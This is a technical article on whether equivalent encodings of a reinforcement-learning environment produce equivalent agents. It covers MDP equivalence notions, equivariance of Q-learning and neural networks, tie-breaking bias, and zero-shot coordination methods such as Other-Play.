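# Do equivalent versions of an environment produce equivalent reinforcement-learning agents?

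## Environments, learning algorithms and kinds of equivalence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program's task is called the environment, and it consists of a set of situations, called states, a set of available actions and a rule for what follows each action. There is always more than one way to write an environment down. For example, a programmer can number the squares of a maze from the top or from the bottom, score a win as 1 point or 100, and count a diagonal step as one move or two. Each way of writing the environment down is called an encoding, and it specifies the names of states and actions, the reward numbers, the order of moves and the time step.

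Stanton, Dermoudy and Ollington (2023), in *Representation-Induced Algorithmic Bias*, ran fourteen learning algorithms on four theoretically equivalent encodings of one simple game and found that the algorithms' behaviour varied significantly between them. How surprising this is depends on what "equivalent" means, since the word covers several relations between environments, some far weaker than others.

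### Markov decision processes and learning algorithms

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy assigns each state a probability for each action. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so that a low γ gives distant rewards little weight. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A best policy is one with the highest expected return, and its Q-values satisfy the Bellman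 equation

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, ·) ],

where E is the average over possible next states and max Q(s′, ·) is the largest Q-value available in the next state.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with three cells, L, M and R. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, the agent never leaves R, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving right is then worth 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976, from M and about 0.857 from L. Moving left from M is worth about 0.79 because it delays the reward, so the best policy is to move right in both cells.

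That calculation requires the transition probabilities. A learning algorithm has to do without them: it is a procedure that turns experience into a policy, and the policy that one training run produces is what the word "agent" means from here on. Q-learning, the simplest widely used example, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes one entry:

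Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The update does not specify how the learner picks its actions. Under epsilon-greedy choice, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest entry. Under softmax choice, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where lowering the "temperature" τ makes the action with the highest entry more likely. Softmax choice depends on the size of the gaps between entries, while epsilon-greedy choice depends only on which entry is largest, so rescaling the rewards can affect the two differently.

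Problems too large for a table need other methods. DQN (deep Q-network) is a form of Q-learning that estimates the Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. It trains the network on stored past experience and derives its policy from the estimates. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return. This makes actions that led to high returns more probable. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. It also learns a value function, but only to make the gradient estimates less noisy.

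### Games as environments

In a game, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player more reward whatever the other player does: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of policies at which no player gains by changing policy alone. Both players would get more reward if they both cooperated. With a single player, a Nash equilibrium is a best policy, so the two notions can later be placed on the same scale.

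In a repeated game, the players face the same payoffs every round, and each may base its action on earlier rounds. In self-play, all the players learn with the same algorithm, typically as copies of it. If the opponent's policy is frozen, the learner faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán uses a tit-for-tat opponent, which repeats the learner's last action. The state is the opponent's next move, so there are two states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, the best policy alternates between defecting and cooperating, and with γ = 0.8 it always cooperates. In self-play the opponent is also learning, so the transition probabilities each learner faces drift during training.

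Repeating the game also creates more equilibria. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Two such players each earn 3/(1 − γ), while a player who defects at once earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation holds when γ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The classical folk theorem for repeated games generalises this. If the players are patient enough, almost every feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than 1, the amount a player can secure against a hostile opponent. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the memory of the policies and the discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. A policy with no memory can sustain only mutual defection. The four payoffs alone therefore leave out most of what determines an experiment's result.

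### Kinds of equivalence, from strict to loose

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes three strengths of correspondence between models. In a definitional identity, the two models are the same mathematical object under different names. In an exact reduction, a theorem shows that a map between two different objects preserves the value of every combination of policies, and hence the set of solutions. In a structural analogy, the models are similar in form, but the map does not preserve solutions, or preserves them only under an assumption that often fails. The claim that a learner in self-play faces an MDP is a structural analogy, since it holds only when the opponents are frozen. The distinction was meant for translating between game theory and reinforcement learning, but it works equally well for sorting encodings.

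The strictest relation is isomorphism. Two MDPs are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one map f, taking states to states and actions to actions, such that

P(s, a, s′) = P′(f(s), f(a), f(s′)) and R(s, a, s′) = R′(f(s), f(a), f(s′)),

with matching starting distributions and the same discount factor. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, state the condition for cooperative environments with several agents and hidden states, where f may rename observations and the agents themselves as well. For an example, call the corridor's cells 3, 1 and 2 instead of L, M and R, and swap the words "left" and "right". Any policy π has a translation fπ, which takes action f(a) in state f(s) with the probability that π gives to a in s, and the two earn the same expected return. Isomorphism preserves everything except the names, and so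 counts as an identity.

Bisimulation relaxes this by letting several states collapse into one. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of bisimilar states,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), summing over s′ in C.

Two rooms that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper are bisimilar if each action has the same consequences in both. Because bisimulation compares each action only with itself, it does not capture simple symmetries. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, use a two-by-two grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The two remaining squares play the same role, but bisimulation cannot merge them because the agent reaches the goal by going right from one and up from the other.

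An MDP homomorphism can merge states in which different actions play the same role, because it also translates the actions, and may do so differently in each state. It has a map f from the states of the original onto those of a smaller MDP and, for each state s, a map g from the actions available there onto the smaller MDP's actions. The reward for a in s must equal the reward for g(a) in f(s). The probability that g(a) leads from f(s) to f(s′) must equal the total probability that a leads from s to any state that f maps to f(s′). In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, for example, "up" and "right" become one action, "towards the goal", and four states become three. The reduction is exact, so a best policy for the small MDP, translated back, is a best policy for the large one. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that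 translation preserves the value of every policy, including poor ones. The reduction does lose any behaviour that treats the merged states differently.

Another relaxation applies to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations that depend on a state it cannot see. In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) calls two POMDPs equivalent if every policy produces every history of actions and observations with the same probability in both, so an agent could never tell which one it was in. Counterfactual equivalence is stricter. It considers several agents who face the same random outcomes, so that any two who take the same action in the same state on the same turn get the same result, and it requires every combination of their histories to have the same probability in both POMDPs.

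Armstrong's example has two actions, each leading to one of two outcomes with equal probability. In the first version, a separate coin is tossed for each action when the agent takes it. In the second, the coin for one of the actions is tossed in advance and the result is hidden in the starting state. This version is counterfactually equivalent to the first. In the third, a single coin is tossed in advance and determines the outcome of both actions. A single agent still gets either outcome with equal probability, whichever action it takes. But if two agents took different actions under the same toss, comparing their results would reveal the difference, because only two of the four combinations of outcomes can occur. The third version is therefore equivalent to the others but not counterfactually equivalent. Equivalence is enough for a learning algorithm that uses only its own observations,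 because its experience has the same distribution in equivalent environments. Counterfactual equivalence matters when an experimenter compares two agents by running them with the same random numbers in the environment.

Armstrong also proves that, for any finite number of turns, every POMDP has a counterfactually equivalent one in which only the starting state is random. The proof's construction draws every random outcome beforehand, one for each state, action and turn, and stores the list in the hidden state. This can greatly increase the number of states. The general construction gives 488,281,250 states for the two-action example, although a version made by hand needs eight.

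Much looser is the requirement that two environments have the same best policies. Here the states, actions and transitions usually stay put and the rewards change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise exactly which changes qualify. New rewards R₂ keep the best policies of R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

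E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value, and the condition makes the old best actions, and no others, attain it. Potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses that cancel out over a run, is the best-known case of such an optimum-preserving change. The condition puts few limits on everything below the top. Suppose an agent chooses once among three buttons paying 3, 2 and 0, and a new encoding makes them pay 3, 0 and 2. The best policy is the same, while second and third place have traded.

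With several players, the corresponding requirement is that the game keeps its equilibria. If the row player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are doubled and the column player's are left alone, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the single round, but comparing the two players' scores is no longer meaningful. Doubling is a positive affine change, which multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive constant and adds a constant. Such changes never alter a player's best responses. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proved conversely that, among transformations that act player by player and strategy by strategy, only positive affine ones keep the equilibria of every game. Other transformations may still keep the equilibria of a particular game.

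One of the loosest kinds of equivalence allows order-preserving changes, which replace payoffs with other numbers in the same ranking. Replacing the 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 leaves each player's best reply to a definite action unchanged, and mutual defection is still the equilibrium of a single round. In the repeated game, however, grim trigger now needs a γ of at least 97/99 (about 0.98) to sustain cooperation, up from 1/2. Taking turns at exploiting each other now averages 50 per round instead of 2.5, while steady cooperation still yields 3. An order-preserving change can also alter a single agent's best choice when outcomes are random. A sure 3 beats an even gamble between 5 and 0 but loses to one between 100 and 0. Two encodings that share only a ranking may therefore have different best policies. Skalse and colleagues note that a ranking of outcomes is not enough information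 to find the best policy in environments with randomness.

### Three questions about two encodings

People who claim that two encodings of an environment are equivalent often conflate three questions: whether the encodings have the same optimal policies, whether training in them produces the same distribution of agents, and whether a single trained agent acts the same in both. In each case, "the same" means the same after translating any names that differ between the encodings.

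The best policies depend only on the environment. The distribution of trained agents also depends on the learning algorithm. The algorithm's randomness comes from a seed, a number fixed at the start of each training run, so training with many seeds produces a distribution of agents for each encoding. If these distributions differ between two encodings, there is training-time sensitivity. A finished agent's behaviour depends on its particular policy and how that policy responds to inputs. If the agent behaves differently when tested in two encodings, there is test-time sensitivity.

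Two versions of an environment can have the same optimal policies and still produce different agents, partly because there may be several optimal policies. In the lever game that Treutlein and colleagues discuss, two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine. If the learning algorithm breaks ties in favour of the lowest number, renumbering the levers can make it settle on a different physical lever, although the two encodings are isomorphic.

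Two versions of an environment can share an optimal policy but affect learning differently, and an algorithm may never reach the optimum. Take a softmax learner whose table holds 3 and 5 for two actions, at temperature 1. It picks the worse action about 12% of the time. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, so that the entries become 30 and 50, it picks the worse action about twice in a billion tries. It has practically stopped exploring, though the best policy is the same. An epsilon-greedy Q-learner whose table starts at zero would make the same choices as before, since every entry grows tenfold and their order doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues have a more general result for a policy that applies a softmax of fixed temperature to the optimal advantages (how much each action's value exceeds or falls short of the state's value). The only reward changes that leave this policy unchanged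 are potential-based shaping and redistributing rewards among possible next states without altering their average. Rescaling is not among them. They also warn that practical algorithms often miss the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. In the three-button example, a learner that gets stuck on the second button earns 2 in one encoding and nothing in the other.

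Learning can proceed differently in an environment and in an exact reduction of it. Halvagal and colleagues ran Q-learning on a maze and on its smaller homomorphic image, and learning was faster on the smaller version. Garrido-Merchán makes the theoretical point that a reduction that is valid for computing a solution from a known model is not necessarily usable by a learner that has only samples.

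A trained agent can fail in an equivalent version of its environment if its policy is run there unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues describe a second lever game with two levers, where matching pays 1 and failing to match costs 1, and then swap the names of the second player's levers. The policy "both pull lever 1" is optimal in the original game but loses a point every round in the renamed one. It would be optimal there too if it were translated to the new names, but a trained agent does not do this on its own.

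Good performance on a task is also not enough to predict what an agent will do when its inputs change. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO networks of nearly identical architecture on the maze until both solved it. In the DQN network, states that the homomorphism merges had similar activations, whereas in the PPO network, states that share a best action had similar activations. Overlap between the two groupings does not explain the PPO result, because the homomorphism merges only 5% of the pairs of states that share a best action. The experiment varied the algorithm and kept the encoding fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about equivalent environments, but it shows that two successful agents can differ in which states they treat as alike.

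Training-time and test-time sensitivity can also occur separately. An algorithm may produce agents in two encodings that are correct translations of each other, yet each agent may fail when moved to the other encoding. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random acts the same under any renaming of its actions, even if the algorithm that produced it is sensitive to the renaming.

### Equivariant learning algorithms

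For isomorphic environments there is a precise condition under which training-time sensitivity is absent. Treutlein and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a function σ that takes an environment D and returns a probability distribution σ(D) over policies. Let f be a renaming, fD the renamed environment, and fσ(D) the distribution that results from drawing a policy from σ(D) and translating it by f. The algorithm is equivariant if

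σ(fD) = fσ(D) for every renaming f.

This means that training in the renamed environment produces the correspondingly renamed agents with the same probabilities. The equation relates distributions, so two runs with the same seed, one in each environment, may still produce agents that are not renamed versions of each other. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses the same idea for supervised learning, where the renaming permutes the labels of the training examples. A deterministic algorithm must then return exactly the permuted function, while a randomised one need only match in distribution.

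Breaking ties by choosing the lowest-numbered option violates the equivariance condition, while breaking them at random satisfies it. Treutlein and colleagues conjecture that a neural-network algorithm should also be equivariant if each state, action or observation enters the network as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and if the optimiser treats all coordinates alike. The random starting weights then give no name an advantage over another. They left a rigorous treatment to later work.

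An equivariant algorithm can still perform badly, and separate runs of it can produce different agents. In the game with ten levers, any reordering of the nine equal levers maps the environment onto itself, so an equivariant algorithm must give all nine the same probability. If self-play always ends on one of these nine, each has probability 1/9. Two agents from separate runs then match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average, whereas they would have earned 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever. Equivariance also constrains only how an algorithm responds to renaming. Doubling the rewards or splitting a move in two gives an environment that is not isomorphic to the original, so an equivariant algorithm may respond to such a change in any way.

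## Renaming states, observations and actions

Isomorphic environments differ only in their labels, so renaming is the mildest way to change an encoding. If a learning algorithm behaves differently after renaming, some step of its computation depends on the labels. Tabular Q-learning is simple enough to check every step where this could happen.

### Tabular Q-learning

Let f rename the states and actions of an environment D, and let fD be the renamed environment. Write Q for the learner's table in D and Q′ for the table of a second learner in fD. Q-learning is equivariant under three conditions:

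- The starting tables match, so that Q′(f(s), f(a)) = Q(s, a) for every state and action. A table full of zeros always satisfies this.
- The rule for choosing actions uses only the numbers in the current row of the table and treats equal numbers equally. Softmax choice qualifies, and so does epsilon-greedy choice with random tie-breaking.
- The learning rate α is constant, or depends only on things like the number of visits to an entry.

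The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The claim is that after t steps, every history in D has the same probability as its translation in fD, and the two tables still match after those histories. This is true at t = 0 because the starting tables and the distributions over starting states match.

Suppose the claim holds after t steps, with the first learner in state s and the second in f(s). The row for f(s) contains the same numbers as the row for s in a different order, so the second learner picks f(a) with the same probability as the first picks a. Because the environments are isomorphic, f(a) leads from f(s) to f(s′) with the same probability as a leads from s to s′, and the reward r is the same. The second learner then makes the update

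Q′(f(s), f(a)) ← Q′(f(s), f(a)) + α [ r + γ max Q′(f(s′), ·) − Q′(f(s), f(a)) ].

Every term on the right equals its counterpart in D. This includes the maximum, because f maps the actions one to one and reordering a row does not change its largest number. The new entries therefore match, no other entry has changed, and the claim holds after t + 1 steps. At the end of training, the second learner has the policy fπ with the same probability that the first has π, so σ(fD) = fσ(D).

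Random starting values need to match only in distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, because rearranging them does not change their joint distribution.

The proof also shows why two runs with the same seed can differ. A program typically assigns each action an interval between 0 and 1, in order of index, then draws a random number and takes the action whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.3 may select action 0 in both encodings, although action 0 means "left" in one and "right" in the other. Only the probabilities agree between encodings, so a test of equivariance has to compare many runs.

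### Ties broken by index

Ordinary code often violates the second condition. The argmax function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns the position of the first maximum, so a learner that uses it on a row of zeros always gets action 0.

The effect can be large even in the three-cell corridor. Suppose the learner starts in the middle cell, M, with a table of zeros and ε = 0.1. Nothing in the table changes until the agent first enters the rewarded cell, R, because all rewards and estimates are zero until then. If p is the probability of moving one cell right in a single step and q the probability of moving one cell left, the expected number of steps from M to R is

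1/p + q/p².

If the programmer makes "left" action 0, the learner chooses it 95% of the time. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, so the probability of moving right, p, is 0.04 and the probability of moving left, q, is 0.76. The first reward then takes 500 steps on average. If "right" is action 0, p and q swap values and the average falls to about 1.4 steps. With random tie-breaking, it is 5 steps.

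With enough training, all three learners find the best policy, so the difference in this corridor is temporary. If training stops after 200 steps, the difference might remain, and an experimenter could conclude that Q-learning solves one encoding and fails on the other. The bias can also last when there are several best policies. In a two-by-two grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, going up first and going right first are equally good. The agent tries the action with the lower number first and usually keeps choosing it. Swapping the numbers then changes which square the agent visits on the way to the goal, but the return stays the same.

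The remedy is to choose at random among all the maxima. Adding small independent random numbers to the starting table also works. Each run then has its own bias, but no label is favoured across runs.

### Neural networks and the order of their inputs

Networks with random starting weights seldom produce exact ties, so the index of an action matters less. The architecture can still make the labels matter. In a fully connected network, every unit of the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. Let x be the list of pixels in an image, W the matrix of first-layer weights and T a matrix that shuffles the pixels. A network with first-layer weights WTᵀ gives the same output for the shuffled image Tx as the original network gives for x, because

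WTᵀTx = Wx.

Training preserves this match. The gradient for the first layer is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal reaching that layer. For the shuffled image it is δ(Tx)ᵀ = (δxᵀ)Tᵀ, so its columns are shuffled in the same way as those of the weights. Two networks that match before a gradient step therefore still match after it. If the starting weights are independent and identically distributed, W and WTᵀ have the same distribution, so training on the shuffled images produces corresponding predictions with the same probabilities as training on the originals.

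*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. With plain gradient descent and Gaussian starting weights, the result holds even for rotations of the whole input space. With Adam and AdaGrad, which scale each weight's step separately, it holds for shuffles and changes of sign but not for rotations. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) adapts the proof to a two-layer network that learns modular addition.

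These theorems concern a fixed set of training examples, whereas a reinforcement learner collects its own. An induction like the one for Q-learning may extend them to this case. If the two networks match at some point in training, their action probabilities match, so their next experiences have the same distribution, and so do their next updates. The output layer has one unit per action, and independent starting weights make those units interchangeable too.

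All of this holds only if renaming the states only shuffles the network's inputs, as it does when each state enters the network as a vector with a single 1. If the program instead feeds in the cell's number as a single input, numbering the corridor's cells 1, 2, 3 from left to right creates a different learning problem from numbering them 3, 1, 2, because a network tends to give similar outputs for nearby numbers.

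A convolutional network is sensitive to shuffled pixels by design. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, and each unit combines a patch of neighbouring pixels. After a shuffle, a patch contains pixels from all over the original image, and rearranging the filter's weights cannot undo that. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports an experiment that applied one fixed shuffle to all training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On the shuffled digits, a network made of only the convolutional network's final, fully connected layers was more accurate than the whole network throughout training.

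An algorithm that ignores the order of its input features can need more training examples, as Li and colleagues illustrate with a simple task. Each example is a list of d numbers, all zero except for one that is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. The predictions of a rotation-equivariant algorithm can depend only on the inner products between the new example and the training examples. If the non-zero position never occurred in training, all these products are zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With d/2 training examples, at least half of the positions never occur in training. For another task, they prove that the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as d², while a convolutional network needs only a constant number. The order of pixels in an image carries information about the task that a convolutional network uses, so full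 equivariance is usually not worth having for images.

A more modest aim is to respect only the symmetries of the environment, meaning the renamings that map it onto itself. CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, looks the same in a mirror if "left" and "right" trade places. An equivariant network builds such symmetries into its weights, so that its policy satisfies π(ga | gs) = π(a | s) for every symmetry g in a chosen group. One way to get this from any network is to average its outputs over the group:

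π̄(a | s) = (1/|G|) Σ π(ga | gs), summing over the |G| symmetries g.

Symmetry-based data augmentation adds mirrored copies of the agent's experience to the training data without changing the architecture. This pushes the network towards symmetry but does not guarantee it. Both methods need a list of the symmetries in advance, and neither handles renamings outside that list.

An equivariant learning algorithm can still produce agents that are not equivariant. Training a fully connected network from random starting weights, for example, favours neither left nor right across many runs, but any single agent it produces may well favour one of them. An equivariant network prevents this in every agent.

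### Re-textured video games

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment on renamed observations that compared people with a learning algorithm. The experiment used a simple platform game and a second version with the same rules but new textures, so that ladders, enemies and the goal no longer looked like what they were. Forty people who played the original finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty needed two minutes and 6,500 presses for the redrawn version. The algorithm, which started without prior knowledge, took about 4 million actions in both. It used a curiosity-based method, which rewards exploration, because the game gives no points before the end.

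A larger game, with 120 players for each version, showed which visual cues people relied on. The original version took 1.8 minutes on average. Replacing the objects with plain coloured blocks raised this to 4.3 minutes, and scattering decoy blocks among the objects raised it to 7.7. A version that hid all of these cues at once took 20 minutes, and the average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 40. Renaming the actions by reversing the arrow keys had a smaller effect, raising the time to close to 3 minutes.

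The learner could not solve this larger game, so Dubey and colleagues tested it on modified versions of the small one. Its training time did not change significantly in three of the four modifications. In the fourth, the platforms no longer shared a texture, nor did the ladders, and the learner needed nearly twice as many steps. They attribute the slowdown to the convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere and so learns faster when things that look alike behave alike. This modification also only renames observations, since each original screen still corresponds to one modified screen, but it affects how fast a convolutional network learns.

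The learner's averages come from only five successful seeds per version, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. The contrast with people is still clear, but it applies only to learners trained from scratch, because names already carry meaning for a language model from pretraining.

### Same network, different algorithm

The learning algorithm also affects which states a network treats as alike. Halvagal and colleagues designed their maze experiment to isolate this influence, and found that DQN's activations followed the task's symmetries while PPO's followed shared best actions. The maze copies a labyrinth from a study of mice and requires six two-way decisions to reach the goal. Both networks received overhead images of the maze and had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. DQN trained for 10,000 episodes and PPO for 4 million steps. The researchers then recorded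 each network's activations in every state and computed the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of states.

The MDP homomorphism merges 2.4% of these state pairs, and 30% of all the pairs share a best action. Of the merged pairs, 62% also share a best action, so some similarity in the DQN between states that share a best action is unavoidable.

DQN and PPO differ in their data as well as their objective. DQN reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. The researchers therefore added SARSA, which learns Q-values as DQN does but from fresh data as PPO does. In a smaller maze, its activations followed the task's symmetries, as DQN's did. This suggests that the objective, rather than the data, is the cause. It doesn't show that DQN detects symmetry as such, because the value function in this maze groups states the same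 way as the homomorphism. A network that only sorted states by value would look the same.

In CartPole and the video game Pong, where no exact reduction was available, the researchers compared states with their mirror images. Only DQN's activations were more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs of states, and in Pong the difference was slight.

To test whether this affects performance, they trained each algorithm for 10 million steps on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), replaced the output layer and continued training on another. They compared the final scores with those of agents trained only on the second game. Earlier training raised DQN's average score in five of the six combinations, once by only 0.01, and PPO's in one. DQN gained most when it moved from Space Invaders to Breakout, which has the same axis of symmetry. It scored 5.45, compared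 with 4.15 without the earlier training. When it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, which has a different axis, it scored 5.9, compared with 11.8 without the earlier training. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used three seeds and several of the gains were smaller than the spread between runs.

In a comparison more relevant to encodings, the researchers rotated the agents' training screens and found that DQN's average return stayed more stable than PPO's. They describe the link between symmetric activations and performance as a correlation. To test whether it is causal, they would have to induce symmetric activations in PPO and check whether its performance changed.

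### Agents from separate runs

An algorithm can be perfectly equivariant and still produce agents that are not interchangeable. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the lever game, in which nine levers pay 1 and a tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents from separate runs pick the same lever only one time in nine. In the paper's experiment with 30 seeds, they scored 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

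Researchers call this kind of pairing cross-play. If J is the expected return of a team, π₁ and π₂ are the two halves of one trained pair, and π′₁ and π′₂ are the halves of another, the cross-play score is

½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ].

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a learning algorithm whose agents score well in cross-play without having met before. As a practical example, Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Self-play teaches each pair to swerve to the same side, but the side is arbitrary, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

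Hu and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Other-Play. In each training episode, every agent gets its own randomly chosen symmetry of the environment and observes and acts through that renaming. An agent can then no longer rely on its partner to use the same names. In the lever game, suppose both agents put a total probability m on the nine equal levers and 1 − m on the tenth. Because the nine levers are shuffled separately for each agent, two agents who both choose among them match one time in nine, however they divide up m. The expected return is

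m²/9 + 0.9(1 − m)².

This is 0.11 at m = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at m = 0, so both agents learn to pull the tenth lever. Self-play would never choose that lever, because it can get 1 by always choosing the same one of the other nine. In the experiment, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with new partners. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gets the same result by restricting the agents to equivariant policies. Such a policy must give the nine levers equal probability, so the best one always pulls the tenth.

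Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a harder test. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other hints about colour or number, and try to build five coloured stacks, for at most 25 points. The five colours can be reordered in 120 ways, each of which is a symmetry. Hu and colleagues started from an existing learning algorithm, SAD, and trained twelve agents per method, with three seeds for each of four network architectures. Some versions also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable.

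| Method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost identically with training partners, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07, so training scores alone give no reason to prefer any of them. The extra task, which has nothing to do with renaming colours, helped slightly more than Other-Play did on its own, so arbitrary colour names were not the only source of failure. Other-Play also allows private conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

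In a small test in the same paper, twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Across 20 comparisons of games with the same deck of cards, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 and tied in two.

### The label-free coordination problem

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best possible algorithm for agents that share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this setting and found a gap in the argument. In their label-free coordination game, several designers face the same underlying problem, but each receives it with its own random relabeling. Each designer trains a whole team and keeps one member. The evaluation translates these agents back into the original labels and has them play together. The label-free coordination problem is to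 find one learning algorithm to recommend to all the designers.

Other-Play solves this problem if its objective has a single best policy, but sometimes there are several. Suppose the agents play two rounds of the game with two levers, scoring 1 for matching and −1 for failing to match, and see each other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only choose at random, so they score zero on average. If they match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch, and these two conventions are equally good. Either one scores 1 in the second round after a match and zero on average after a mismatch, for an average total of 0.5. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the average total is −0.5. An algorithm that learns each convention half the time therefore averages zero in cross-play.

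No renaming turns "repeat" into "switch", since neither convention mentions a particular lever. That is why training under random renamings cannot choose between them.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore added a tie-breaking step. Each designer trains several Other-Play teams, uses a function that ignores labels to compute a number from each team's typical histories, and keeps the team with the highest number. The researchers proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem. In two small games, with up to 32 teams to choose from, its cross-play scores came close to the theoretical optimum.

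They did not find this solution satisfactory. In the experiments, the scoring function was a neural network with random weights, and every designer had to use the same one. This amounts to agreeing on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to exclude. They concluded that the formal problem does not capture the point of the informal one, and suggested that designers should be allowed to share general ideas for an algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

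### Newer results on cross-play

Other-Play requires the symmetries to be specified beforehand. Many policy-gradient methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that this bonus can sometimes make specifying the symmetries unnecessary. They prove that if its weight exceeds some finite threshold, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the environment. The theorem assumes a table of parameters and exact, infinitely small gradient steps.

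One of the paper's examples is a game with three actions. If both players choose the first action, or both the second, they earn 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. Each self-play run settles on one of the two conventions worth 2, so agents from separate runs average zero when paired. With a weight somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2, the runs no longer split between the two conventions. After training, the researchers keep only each agent's most probable action, which here is the third, and every pair earns 1.

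In Hanabi, ordinary PPO with a recurrent network and an entropy weight of 0.05 achieved higher cross-play scores between agents trained with different seeds than all the earlier specialised algorithms. But in Yokai, another cooperative card game, an entropy weight high enough to make agents from all seeds agree also made them play extremely badly. The paper also describes a game in which the agents provably end up with a worse policy than the best symmetric one.

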